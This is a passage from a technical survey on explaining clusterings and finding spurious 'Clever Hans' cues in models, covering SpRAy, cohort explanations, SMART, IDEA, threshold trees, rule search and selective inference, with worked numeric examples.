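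1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the classifier's score back through its layers to the pixels.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Cluster them with spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the strength of the separation to decide which groups a person should look at.

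SpRAy sorted the "horse" images of an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, into four groups. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture, which about a fifth of the horse images had. One of these two groups contained portrait-format images and the other landscape-format images, probably because the tag was in a different place in each format. One cue can therefore produce several groups.

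The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so a second discovery is better evidence that clustering is useful. Clustering revealed that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make the images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

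When there are many classes, there can be too many groups to inspect. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how clearly the groups within each class separate, so that people can start with the most suspicious classes. Heatmaps can also come from the network's inner layers, where cues that overlap in the image may be easier to tell apart. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), this approach revealed a set of endoscopy images in which the model focused on the insertion tube, although the set did not stand out clearly from the rest.

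Rare cues are harder to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used training sets of 800 images, of which only 8 broke the link between cue and class. They report that SpRAy struggled with such imbalance and with complex features. Finding no suspicious groups is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

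Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for accidental cues used by models trained without class labels. They explained why a model represents two images as similar by dividing the similarity among pairs of image regions, and did not cluster the explanations. A model trained on medical images matched chest X-rays of Covid patients by the text printed on them. A classifier built on this model correctly classified 88.6% of test images, averaged over the two classes, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without Covid in the more varied of its two data sources.

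CLIP, a widely used general image model, relied on a logo to match garbage trucks. When researchers inserted the logo into every truck image, CLIP's accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Applications built on CLIP can inherit this flaw.

### Cohort explanations

A cohort explanation describes the model's behaviour for one group of data points. The simplest version averages the attributions of the group's members, but those attributions can depend on how the model treats data points outside the group. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this with a function that equals x1 + x2 when x6 ≤ 0 and x3 + x4 otherwise. The features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

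For a point with a negative x6, x3 has no influence on the prediction, but its SHAP value is still 0.25·x3, and that of x1 is 0.75·x1. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.8, x3 gets 0.20, more than the 0.15 for x1, which the model does use. This is because x3 enters before x6 in half of the orders, when the average still includes points for which x3 matters. Amoukou and Brunel consider this a fundamental flaw. It can also be seen as the answer to a different question, since SHAP values compare a point with the whole population.

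Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CohEx*, avoid the problem by recomputing the attributions inside each group:

1. Pick random data points as centres and assign every point to the nearest centre by its raw features.
2. Compute each point's attributions using only its own group for comparison.
3. Add or remove centres so that the attributions within each group become more alike.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop improving, then start again from other random centres and keep the best result.

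In a group where x6 is always negative, x3 now gets exactly 0. Meng and colleagues tested the method on a model of hourly bike rentals, using SHAP values and four groups. They compared it with VINE, a version of REPID adapted to SHAP values, and their own method without the recomputation. They also replaced the model's predictions outside a group with random ones to see how much the group's explanation changed.

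| Method | Spread of attributions within groups | Change when predictions outside the group change | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| Without recomputation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx has the best values in the first two columns, where lower is better. The spread is smaller partly because SHAP values automatically shrink when the comparison group resembles the point. In a group of one, they would all be zero. The last column is the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. An index of 44% means that a second run would place many of the data points differently.

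Amoukou and Brunel changed the attribution method. They retrained the model without each feature in turn, recorded how much the squared error grew at every data point, and clustered these increases. They used each group's average increases to explain its members. In the function with x6, this identified 97% of the features in use, compared with 41% for SHAP values and 53% for LIME. The flaw described above doesn't easily explain the SHAP figure, because exact SHAP values with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 should identify about 80%.

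Clustering the raw features and averaging the same increases identified 89%, so the choice of what to cluster mattered less than the choice of attribution. In the most complex of the three simulations, the choice of what to cluster made almost no difference (67% against 65%). The number of groups also mattered little for the function with x6, where k-means with 2 to 20 groups always identified between 96% and 98%.

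Squared errors have no sign, so clustering on them can miss groups completely. If the function is x2 where x1 is positive and −x2 elsewhere, both halves of the data have the same error increases, although x2 has opposite effects in them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to the list before clustering.

### How the groups can mislead

Any error in the attributions carries over into the groups. LIME's attributions, for example, vary between runs. When Meng and colleagues used LIME instead of SHAP for the bike rentals, agreement between repeated runs was below 2% for every method, including REPID.

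Correlated features cause a similar problem. When two features are interchangeable, a model can use either, and the attributions depend on which one it uses. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) shows this by clustering fitted models instead of data points. In a simulation with two copies of the same signal, 50 fitted models formed five groups that differed only in how they divided the attribution between the copies. The first copy's share ranged from 98% in one group to 5% in another. A single forest may also use one copy in some branches and the other copy elsewhere, so that patients appear to have different reasons for their predictions when they do not. Adding up the SHAP values of such features before clustering removes this false difference.

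The average of a group may also describe none of its members. If P and Q from the first table were in one group, their average SHAP values would be 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for x3. Both x1 and x2 would appear to contribute moderately, although P's prediction depends entirely on x1 and Q's on x2. Reporting the spread of each feature's SHAP values, or showing a typical member instead of the average, makes such a mixture visible.

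Similar attributions do not imply similar effects either. Q and R have the same SHAP values, but raising x1 by 1 adds 1 to Q's prediction and 10 to R's. An analyst who wants groups that respond alike to a treatment should therefore group data points by their forward marginal effects, as the trees in the previous section do.

### Checking a group

The first check is to look at the members' original data. If a group seems to depend on a source tag, most of its images should have the tag, and the tag should be less common in other groups. For tables, the analyst can compare the raw values of members and non-members and look at the members farthest from the group's centre, where a mixture is most likely to show. The groups may also reflect something simpler than the proposed reasons. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features*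 tested whether its patient groups were just age groups by clustering again within a band of middle-aged patients.

Looking at a cluster's members can only suggest which cue the model uses. To test whether the model uses that cue, the analyst has to change it and see whether the prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse images, which greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score. The neural network's score stayed almost the same, so the cut had not simply made the images harder to recognise. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Changing the padding around aeroplane images also strongly affected the neural network.

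With tabular data, a forward marginal effect provides the same test. If blood pressure explains a group's high predicted risk, lowering the members' blood pressure to normal should reduce their predicted risk substantially, and by more than in groups with other explanations. The altered records must still resemble real patients, or the test measures how the model extrapolates.

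## Explaining clusters by changing features and reassigning points

The groups in the last two sections described a model that predicts an outcome. When a hospital clusters its patients by their measurements alone, the analyst may want to know which features put a patient in cluster 1 rather than cluster 2. Many analysts project the data onto two artificial axes and plot it, but the plot no longer shows the original features. Others train a classifier to predict the cluster labels and then explain the classifier, but the classifier may not match the clustering exactly. The main methods in this section use the clustering directly. They change feature values and check which cluster each changed point falls into.

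### How to reassign a point

The rule for placing a changed point into one of the existing clusters depends on the algorithm.

K-means represents each cluster by its centre, the average of its members, and a changed point is assigned to the nearest centre. Suppose three clusters have their centres at (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The squared distances from the point P = (−1, −2) to these centres are 1, 5 and 25, so P belongs to cluster 1. If x1 rises from −1 to 1, the squared distances become 9, 5 and 17, and P moves to cluster 2.

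A Gaussian mixture model describes each cluster by a normal distribution with its own spread, and a changed point goes to the cluster with the highest probability, which may not be the one with the nearest centre. For example, with one feature and two equally common clusters, the first could have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second mean 6 and standard deviation 3. A point at 2.5 is closer to the first mean, but the second cluster is nearly four times as probable there.

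Hierarchical clustering merges points step by step and produces no centres or probabilities that could be used to reassign a changed point. Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm-Agnostic Explainability for Unsupervised Clustering*, give the changed point the label of the nearest data point. Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022), in *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, assign it to the closest cluster, measured by the distance the algorithm used to merge clusters, such as the average distance to all members. The two rules can disagree. If one cluster contains the values 0, 1 and 4 and the other 8, 8.5 and 9, a point at 5.9 is nearest to the 4 and joins the first cluster under the first rule. Its average distance is 4.2 to the first cluster and 2.6 to the second, so it joins the second cluster under the other rule. A report on a hierarchical clustering should therefore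 state which rule the analyst used.

DBSCAN groups points in dense regions into clusters and labels the rest as noise. If a changed point is within the algorithm's distance threshold of a core point (one with many neighbours), Ellis and colleagues give it that core point's label.

### Counting the points that change cluster

Ellis and colleagues used reassignment to adapt permutation feature importance to clustering. Their score, global permutation percent change (G2PC), takes four steps:

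1. Cluster the data and keep the labels.
2. Shuffle one column of the table.
3. Reassign every row to the existing clusters.
4. Record the share of rows whose label changed. Repeat the shuffling, for example 100 times.

A local version, L2PC, explains a single data point. It replaces the point's value for one feature with values from other randomly chosen points, 30 at a time in the paper's tests, and records how often the point changes cluster.

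The highest score G2PC can normally reach depends on the cluster sizes. If one feature alone determines the cluster and there are two equally large clusters, shuffling that feature gives half of the points a value from the other cluster, so the score is 50%. If the clusters contain 90% and 10% of the points, the score is only 2·0.9·0.1 = 18%, although the feature still determines the cluster alone. Scores from different clusterings are therefore hard to compare.

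In their first test, Ellis and colleagues simulated two clusters of 50 points with five features. The cluster means differed by 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and every feature had a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. All five clustering algorithms ranked the features in roughly the expected order, but their scores differed widely. Shuffling the first feature moved about 30% of the points for the mixture model and DBSCAN, but only 2 to 5% for k-means, hierarchical clustering and fuzzy c-means, a version of k-means that gives each point a degree of membership in every cluster.

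The true means and variances explain most of this gap. Ellis and colleagues standardised the features first, which leaves the k-means centres almost equally far apart in features 1, 2 and 3. When a point receives a value of feature 1 from the other cluster, its other features usually keep it in its original cluster, so only about 2% of all points change cluster. A mixture model also accounts for the spread within clusters, which gives feature 1 more weight than all the others together, and about 32% of the points change cluster. A low score can therefore mean that a feature is redundant, as with the total Sobol index of a correlated input. Under k-means, shuffling features 1, 2 and 3 together would change the cluster of about half of the points.

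Ellis and colleagues clustered brain scans of 151 people with schizophrenia and 160 without, using 1,378 features that measure how strongly the activity of two brain regions is correlated. Shuffling any one feature had hardly any effect because the features were redundant. They then shuffled all features within a brain network, or between two networks, as a group, and obtained clear rankings of the groups for k-means and fuzzy c-means. The rankings largely agreed with those from a logistic regression trained to predict the cluster labels, although the regression gave little weight to one of the top four groups for k-means.

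These rankings explain the clusters rather than the illness. The two k-means clusters matched the diagnosis for only 64% of the people, and the fuzzy clusters for 69%. According to the local scores, most people stayed in their cluster whatever changed, and a minority switched easily, probably because they were close to a boundary. In the fuzzy cluster that contained mostly people with schizophrenia, most of those who switched easily were healthy.

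### SMART

Counting all changed points equally lets the largest cluster dominate the score. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose how to score the changes. They called this method PFIC in their 2022 paper and SMART, short for "scoring metric after permutation", in a later version published in 2023 as *Algorithm-Agnostic Feature Attributions for Clustering*.

SMART shuffles and reassigns like G2PC, then builds a table that counts how many points went from each cluster to each other cluster. The default score is F1, which for a single cluster is

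F1 = 2 · (members both before and after) / (members before + members after)

An F1 score of 1 means that no point entered or left the cluster, so a lower score means a more important feature. Suppose there are clusters of 90 and 10 points, and shuffling a feature moves the whole small cluster into the large one but no other points. Only 10% of the points have changed cluster, which makes the feature look minor. But the F1 score is 0.95 for the large cluster and 0 for the small one, and the average of 0.47 reflects the loss of the small cluster.

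Averaging the scores of the clusters in this way gives the macro score. The micro score counts every point equally and is exactly 1 minus G2PC. Scholbeck and colleagues compared the two on simulated data with one cluster of 60 points and three of 20, in which x1 was the defining feature for three of the four clusters. The table shows the median over repeated shuffles, with the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile in brackets:

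| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 minus G2PC) | 0.58 (0.53–0.62) | 0.58 (0.53–0.66) |
| Macro | 0.43 (0.36–0.49) | 0.64 (0.58–0.70) |

The two features are equally important by the micro score, but x1 is clearly more important by the macro score. Scholbeck and colleagues conclude that G2PC fails to identify the more important feature. That is a little harsh, because G2PC correctly shows that either feature moves 42% of the points. Which score is better depends on whether the analyst cares about points or clusters. The macro score also has a weakness, because it gives a cluster of three outliers as much weight as a cluster of a thousand patients.

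An analyst can avoid the choice by reporting a score for each cluster. In a second simulation, with 50 points in cluster 2 and 20 in each of the others, the overall scores hid a sharp contrast:

| Feature | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | All clusters (macro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| x2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Shuffling x2 did not change cluster 1, but shuffling x1 moved almost all of its points to other clusters. The reverse was nearly true of cluster 3. These scores are regional explanations, as the term is used for marginal effects, and each cluster is a region.

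The test on real data used 569 breast tissue samples with 30 features, which describe the shape and size of cell nuclei. Scholbeck and colleagues clustered the samples into two groups without using the diagnosis, ranked the features with SMART, and clustered again on a few features only:

| Features used | Samples whose cluster matched the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 92% |
| 4 ranked highest | 89% |
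| 4 ranked lowest | 52% |

The clusters from the four lowest-ranked features were practically unrelated to the diagnosis, with a correlation of −0.05. This supports the ranking, which came from reassignment and still held when the algorithm ran again. However, the 30 features are ten characteristics recorded in three ways each, so many overlap, and four features drawn at random might also have produced clusters that correlate with the diagnosis. The comparison also relies on the diagnosis, which was not used in the clustering. A more direct test would measure how well the new clusters match the original ones.

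The R package FACT implements SMART. According to its manual, *Feature Attributions for ClusTering* (Funk, Scholbeck and Casalicchio, 2024), SMART currently works only with hard labels, which place each point in exactly one cluster. The package shuffles each feature five times by default, whereas Ellis and colleagues used 100 repeats.

### IDEA

SMART can show that age matters for a cluster but not whether its members are old or young. IDEA ("isolated effect on assignment") shows this with ICE and PD curves that plot the cluster instead of a prediction.

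With hard labels, a point's curve is a step function. In the k-means example, P's label is 1 while x1 is below 0 and then changes to 2. Some algorithms also provide soft labels, which give a point's degree of membership in every cluster. If membership is proportional to exp(−squared distance), P's membership in cluster 1 is 98% at x1 = −1, 88% at x1 = −0.5 and 50% at x1 = 0. The soft curve shows P approaching the boundary before its label changes.

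The global IDEA averages these curves over all data points. For hard labels, the 2022 paper reported the most common cluster at each value of the feature and the share of points assigned to it. The package by Funk and colleagues instead gives the share of points assigned to each cluster, which is an improvement when the shares are close. For example, if 40% of the points go to cluster 1, 35% to cluster 2 and 25% to cluster 3, the older version shows only cluster 1 and its 40%.

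Three features of the tissue samples describe dents in the outline of the nuclei and its compactness. On average, higher values of each feature moved samples towards the cluster that corresponds to cancer, but the individual curves varied widely around the average curves.

Averaging can hide opposite effects here, as it does with PD. Take P = (−1, −2) from cluster 1 and Q = (1, 2) from cluster 3, and set x1 to the same value for both:

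| x1 | Cluster of P | Cluster of Q | Share in cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |

P enters cluster 2 and Q leaves it, so the share in cluster 2 stays at 50%. Someone who saw only this curve would conclude that x1 does not affect membership in cluster 2. Scholbeck and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three clusters in three dimensions. The average membership curve of cluster 3 was fairly flat, while the individual curves rose and fell steeply.

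They then coloured each curve by the cluster its point had started in, and curves from the same cluster had similar shapes. Averaging the curves from each starting cluster is therefore a good default, and the package has an option to record the starting cluster. One average per cluster is not always enough, because two points in a large or elongated cluster can be on different sides of a neighbouring cluster.

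### Searching for the smallest change

IDEA varies features the analyst has chosen, whereas a counterfactual explanation identifies a small change, in any features, that would move a point to another cluster. P reaches the boundary with cluster 2 if x1 rises by 1 or if both features rise by 0.5, and the second change moves P a shorter distance. Hard labels make such changes difficult to find because the label stays the same until the point crosses a boundary. *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) guides the search with soft scores, which significantly improved the explanations in tests on five data sets and two clustering algorithms.

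DBSCAN needs a different measure of distance because its clusters can have any shape, and two points that are close in a straight line may be connected only by a long path through dense regions. *ExDBSCAN* (2026) therefore searches a graph of these connections. It can explain how a point could move to another cluster and how a noise point could join one.

### Reassigning or clustering again

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they keep the clusters fixed, whereas a clustering algorithm would change them if the data changed. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the problem themselves with data that has three clusters. They made a grid by combining every value of one feature with every value of the other, then both reassigned its points to the existing clusters and clustered the grid again. The two approaches gave clusters of visibly different shapes and sizes.

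Scholbeck and colleagues reply that small, isolated changes hardly affect the clusters. This is convincing for k-means when only one point changes, since moving one member of a 50-point cluster by 2 units shifts the centre by only 0.04. It is less convincing for DBSCAN, where one point that lands in a gap can connect two clusters. The reply also doesn't cover SMART, which changes a whole column at once. They accept that reassigning points may then not match the result of reclustering. They explain only the existing clustering, which they treat as a finished model.

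This is reasonable when people will keep using the clusters, for example to sort new customers into existing types. To find out which features create groups in the first place, the analyst has to recluster. *Explainable cluster analysis* (2026) does this many times on random subsets of the features. It scores each feature by the average information it shares with the resulting clusters, counting only runs that used the feature and giving more weight to those with better clusters. Reclustering takes much more computation, and the results vary with the algorithm's random starting values.

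### Whether artificial points are harmless

Like permutation importance and PD, SMART and IDEA create combinations of feature values that never occur. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a clustering has no model that could perform badly on them. They recommend filling the feature space as evenly as possible to show where the boundaries between clusters are.

This argument is only partly right for k-means. K-means defines a point's cluster by its nearest centre, so the label of an artificial point cannot be wrong, and a map of the boundaries is accurate everywhere. But an importance score also depends on how many points fall in each region. Suppose x2 is almost a copy of x1, and two equally large clusters have centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Shuffling x1 turns half of the points into combinations like (1, −1), midway between the centres, and about half of these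 change cluster. This gives a score of 25%, all of it from points that could not exist. Ellis and colleagues warn that correlated features can make their scores unreliable for this reason, and recommend shuffling such features together, which gives a score of 50% in this example.

The argument fails for mixture models because the normal distributions are a fitted model. In the earlier example with means 0 and 6, the second cluster has the wider distribution, so its density falls more slowly far from the data, and below −3.5 it is again the more probable cluster. An IDEA curve over a wide grid would therefore show very low values belonging to the cluster with the high mean. This is ordinary extrapolation, and the usual remedy is to keep the grid within the range of the data.

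### Rewriting a clustering as a neural network

*From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) explains cluster membership by rewriting k-means as a small neural network that gives exactly the same assignments, then applying layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the heatmaps in SpRAy. This doesn't require moving any points.

The first layer compares the point's own cluster c with every competitor k:

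h_k = (squared distance to centre k) − (squared distance to centre c)

The squares of the features cancel in this difference, so h_k is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a layer of a neural network computes. The second layer takes a smooth version of the minimum of all h_k, because a point belongs to c only if it is closer to c than to every other cluster. Multiplying this smooth minimum by a constant that sets how sharp the boundaries are gives the log-odds of membership in c.

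After P has moved to (1, −2) in cluster 2, the comparison with cluster 1 is h_1 = 4·x1 + 4·x2 + 8 = 4, and the comparison with cluster 3 gives 12. Cluster 1 is the closest alternative, so nearly all of the explanation concerns it. The simplest rule assigns contributions of 4 to x1, −8 to x2 and 8 to the constant, so x1 favours cluster 2 and x2 favours cluster 1. These amounts depend on the reference point, which is (0, 0) in this rule. Measured from (−1, −1), halfway between the two centres, the contributions of x1 and x2 are 8 and −4.

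Kauffmann and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with one cluster fixed in advance for each digit. For a "3", the heatmap highlighted two empty areas on the left, where filling them in would turn the digit into an "8". They also compared their heatmaps with four simpler attributions by replacing the most relevant pixels first and recording how quickly the evidence for the cluster fell. Their method did better than the two that took the same time to run and worse than the two that took longer, which had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test.

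In another test, they clustered messages from 20 internet newsgroups. Only 45% of the messages matched the main newsgroup of their cluster, normally a poor result. But the explanations highlighted words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant" in two messages from different newsgroups, which suggests their cluster had a sensible theme of its own. The paper shows only a few such messages, so it does not establish how many clusters make sense.

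The 2019 method covers k-means and two more flexible variants of it, and requires access to the centres or the data behind them, whereas reassignment needs only a rule for placing new points. The two approaches also measure different things when features are redundant. In the five-feature simulation by Ellis and colleagues, feature 1 contributes about 30% of a typical point's k-means score, measured from the midpoint between the centres, but shuffling that feature moves only about 2% of the points to another cluster. Feature 1 is a large part of why the point is in its cluster, but the other features would have been enough to keep it there.

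## Describing clusters by rules and checking that they are real

SMART and IDEA explain a cluster by moving points in and out of it, but many users want a short, simple description that they can apply to a new case by hand, such as "under 35, with at most a bachelor's degree".

### How to judge a description

A good description of a cluster is short and fits most of the cluster's members but few outsiders. Ofek (2024) measures these properties in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*. Coverage is the share of members that fit the description. Separation error is the share of outsiders among all the points that fit it. Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of conditions.

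Ofek's example is a cluster of 373 people in US census records. One description fits 370 of them and 20 people from other clusters, so its coverage is 370/373 = 99% and its separation error is 20/390 = 5%. The table compares this description with two alternatives. Education is on a census scale where 13 means a bachelor's degree.

| Description | Coverage | Separation error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
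| Age 16–48, education 4–13, not a husband | 99% | 5% | 3 |
| Age 16–35, education 4–13 | 95% | 4% | 2 |
| Age 16–53, education 4–14, works 10–72 hours a week | 88% | 4% | 3 |

The description with working hours is no better than the two-condition one in any column, so the analyst can discard it. To choose between the other two, the analyst has to decide whether four points of coverage justify an extra condition.

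A rule for a small cluster can have high overall accuracy even when most of the points that fit it are outside the cluster. Suppose 50 of 5,000 patients belong to a cluster, and a rule fits 45 of them and 99 (2%) of the other patients. The rule sorts 98% of all patients correctly, but 69% of the patients who fit it are outside the cluster.

### Training a classifier on the cluster labels

*EXALT* (Bączek, Bizoń and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that trains a classifier to predict the cluster labels and explains it with SHAP values. The approach works with any clustering algorithm, and the classifier can also assign new points to clusters. The analyst should first check, for each cluster, how well the classifier predicts the labels of points left out of its training.

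SHAP values show which features matter but do not give a rule that a person can apply. Scholbeck and colleagues consider classification trees suitable because they provide decision rules.

### Threshold trees

An ordinary classification tree may need many leaves to reproduce the labels. Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed trees with exactly one leaf per cluster. Ten clusters then need nine cuts, so no description has more than nine conditions, even if the table has a thousand features. Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), has four steps:

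1. Run k-means and label each point with its nearest centre.
2. Consider every cut on a single feature that leaves at least one centre on each side. Count its mistakes, the points that it separates from their own centre.
3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes, and ignore the mistaken points when choosing later cuts.
4. Repeat within each part until every part contains one centre.

For the three centres used earlier, (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), a tree could cut x1 at −1 and at 1. Its rule for cluster 1, x1 ≤ −1, is much easier to apply than the k-means rule, x1 + x2 < −2. However, the tree misplaces some points. For example, (−0.5, −2) belongs to cluster 1, but the tree puts it in cluster 2, which raises the squared distance to its assigned centre from 2.25 to 4.25.

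Counting mistakes matters because the usual splitting criteria can fail badly. Dasgupta and colleagues describe two tight groups of 500 points at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), plus two outliers at (−2, v) and (2, v) that form a third cluster. An ordinary tree cuts between the large groups first because this separates the most points by label, but the cut also splits the two outliers. With three leaves, one outlier then has to share a leaf with a large group. If v is 100, the total squared distance is about 9,980, compared with 8 for the correct clusters. IMM cuts off both outliers first and makes no mistakes.

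### What the tree costs

The price of explainability is the error of the best tree clustering divided by the error of the best unrestricted clustering, on the data where this ratio is largest. For k-means, the error is the sum of squared distances to the centres. For k-medians, which is less sensitive to outliers, it is the sum of absolute differences from the centres in every feature. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for two clusters, the best single cut has at most four times the error of the best unrestricted clustering for k-means, and at most twice the error for k-medians. For k clusters, they proved upper limits that grow with k² for k-means and with k for k-medians.

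Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, lowered the limit for k-medians to

1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)

This is 3.8 for ten clusters and 6.2 for a hundred. A simple algorithm achieves it on average by making random cuts that separate centres until each one is alone.

A special case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a point is at distance d from its own centre and at a much larger distance D from each of the k − 1 others, and every centre lies in a different direction along its own feature. A random cut separates a centre from the point with a probability proportional to the centre's distance, so the first cut removes the point's own centre with a probability of about d/((k − 1)·D). The point is then assigned to a centre at a distance of about D, which adds about d/(k − 1) to its expected distance. If the first cut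 removes a distant centre instead, the next cut adds about d/(k − 2), and so on down to d/1. Adding these terms to the original distance d gives a total of about d·(1 + H). Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse. They also constructed data on which every tree gives a total distance at least about ln k times the optimum when k is large, so the bound can't be improved much.

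For k-means, the worst-case factor by which describing clusters with rules increases the clustering error is at least proportional to k and at most proportional to k·ln ln k. These bounds are close, since ln ln k is only 1.5 for a hundred clusters. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still gives them as the best known. For k-medians, *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a newer proof by an AI research agent that an algorithm without random cuts can also guarantee the factor 1 + H, if the number of clusters or features is fixed.

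These limits are for the worst-case data. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that the factor is close to 1 when the clusters are well separated and have few extreme points. *Explainable k-means. Don't be greedy, plant bigger trees!* (Makarychev and Shan, 2021) reduces the factor for k-means from about k to about the square of log k by allowing the tree a few more leaves than there are clusters.

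Argov and Wagner measured how well such trees reproduce k-means clusters on real data. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, where 100% again means identical groupings. EMN refines IMM by also favouring cuts that leave a similar number of centres on each side, and CART is an ordinary classification tree.

| Data | Features | EMN | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer samples | 30 | 100% | 100% |
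| Iris flowers | 4 | 77% | 77% |
| Dry beans | 16 | 78% | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | 512 | 42% | 23% |
| Small photographs | 512 | 39% | 4% |
| Newsgroup messages | 768 | 16% | 1% |

On tables with named features, the trees keep most of the clustering, and an ordinary tree does almost as well. On images and text, the trees lose more than half of it. The features there are numbers computed by a neural network, so a person would learn nothing from even an accurate rule such as "feature 212 is above 0.3".

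### Building the tree without a clustering

Some methods skip the initial clustering and build the tree directly. ICOT, mentioned by Scholbeck and colleagues, searches for the tree whose leaves score best on a measure of cluster quality. Argov and Wagner link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, then choose cuts that break few links relative to the number of links in each part. Their method also suits clusters without a meaningful centre, such as two interlocking crescents.

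On the dry beans, the tree agreed with the true varieties almost as well as an unrestricted spectral clustering did (57% against 59%). On the handwritten digits, the tree's agreement with the true classes was only 9%, against 75% for the spectral clustering. Building the tree directly therefore does not prevent the loss of agreement that can come from splitting on one feature at a time.

### Searching for rules

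A tree has to describe all clusters at once, and its cuts divide the whole data set. Cluster-Explorer searches for a separate rule for each cluster:

1. Divide every numeric feature into intervals in several different ways. For categories, also allow negations, such as "not a husband".
2. Find all combinations of up to five conditions that fit at least 80% of the cluster. An extra condition can only lower coverage, so once a combination falls below 80%, the search can skip everything that extends it.
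3. Discard rules with a separation error above 30%.
4. Discard any rule that another rule matches or beats on all three measures.

The program first uses small decision trees to pick the most promising features. This made it 14 times faster on average and hardly changed the quality of the rules.

Ofek compared the program with other methods on 98 clusterings of 19 data sets. The combined score is the average of coverage, conciseness and 1 minus the separation error. SkopeRules extracts rules from a random forest trained on the cluster labels.

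| Method | Coverage | Separation error | Conciseness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-Explorer | 82% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SkopeRules | 76% | 11% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 68% | 61% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Rules assembled from SHAP values scored only 0.32, but SHAP was not designed to produce rules. Cluster-Explorer did best on k-means clusters (0.91) and worst on affinity propagation clusters (0.77), which tend to have irregular shapes. A rule made of intervals describes a box, which fits an irregular cluster poorly.

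The combined score rates vague rules too highly. If a cluster contains 30% of the data, a single condition that fits every data point has coverage and conciseness of 1 and a separation error of 0.7. Its combined score is 0.77, higher than the average for SkopeRules. The comparison also favours Cluster-Explorer, which selects its rules by the same three measures. The separate columns for each measure are better evidence, and they show Cluster-Explorer only slightly ahead of SkopeRules, except in conciseness.

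Ofek also asked 12 people with computer science backgrounds to rate descriptions from 1 to 7. Cluster-Explorer averaged 5.9, SkopeRules 3.7 and the decision tree 3.4. Descriptions that showed a typical member of the cluster instead of a rule averaged 1.7. The participants saw each rule's coverage and separation error next to it, so their ratings partly reflect those figures. Asking them to sort new cases with the rules would have been a more direct test.

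Language models can also write cluster descriptions, for example from a sample of the texts in a cluster. To check a description, an analyst can ask people who don't know the labels to decide which texts in a new set fit it, then count how many of the texts they chose belong to the cluster and how many don't.

### Clusters in data that have no groups

A description can score perfectly even when the cluster is not a real group. If k-means divides 100 values drawn from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 into two clusters, it cuts near 0, and the two halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. The rule "above 0" has one condition, and it covers almost every member of the upper cluster and almost no members of the lower one.

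The usual significance test doesn't reveal the problem either. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.6, so the standard error of the difference is 0.6·√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12. The means differ by 1.6, which gives a t-statistic of about 13, well above the usual significance threshold of 2.

That threshold applies only if the groups were formed without looking at the values. K-means forms them so that the values within each group are close together, which pushes the means apart. Repeating the experiment with new draws from the same distribution usually gives a t between about 11 and 16, so a value of 13 is to be expected when there is only one group. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this use of the same data for clustering and testing "double dipping". It is common in genetics, where researchers cluster cells and then test which genes differ between the clusters.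 *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) reports that the leading software for such analyses runs this test with only a warning to interpret the results cautiously.

### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects the test by accounting for how the groups arose. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) calculate how often the cluster means would differ by at least the observed amount if the true means were equal, counting only data sets that produce the same clusters. Chen and Witten extended the test to k-means.

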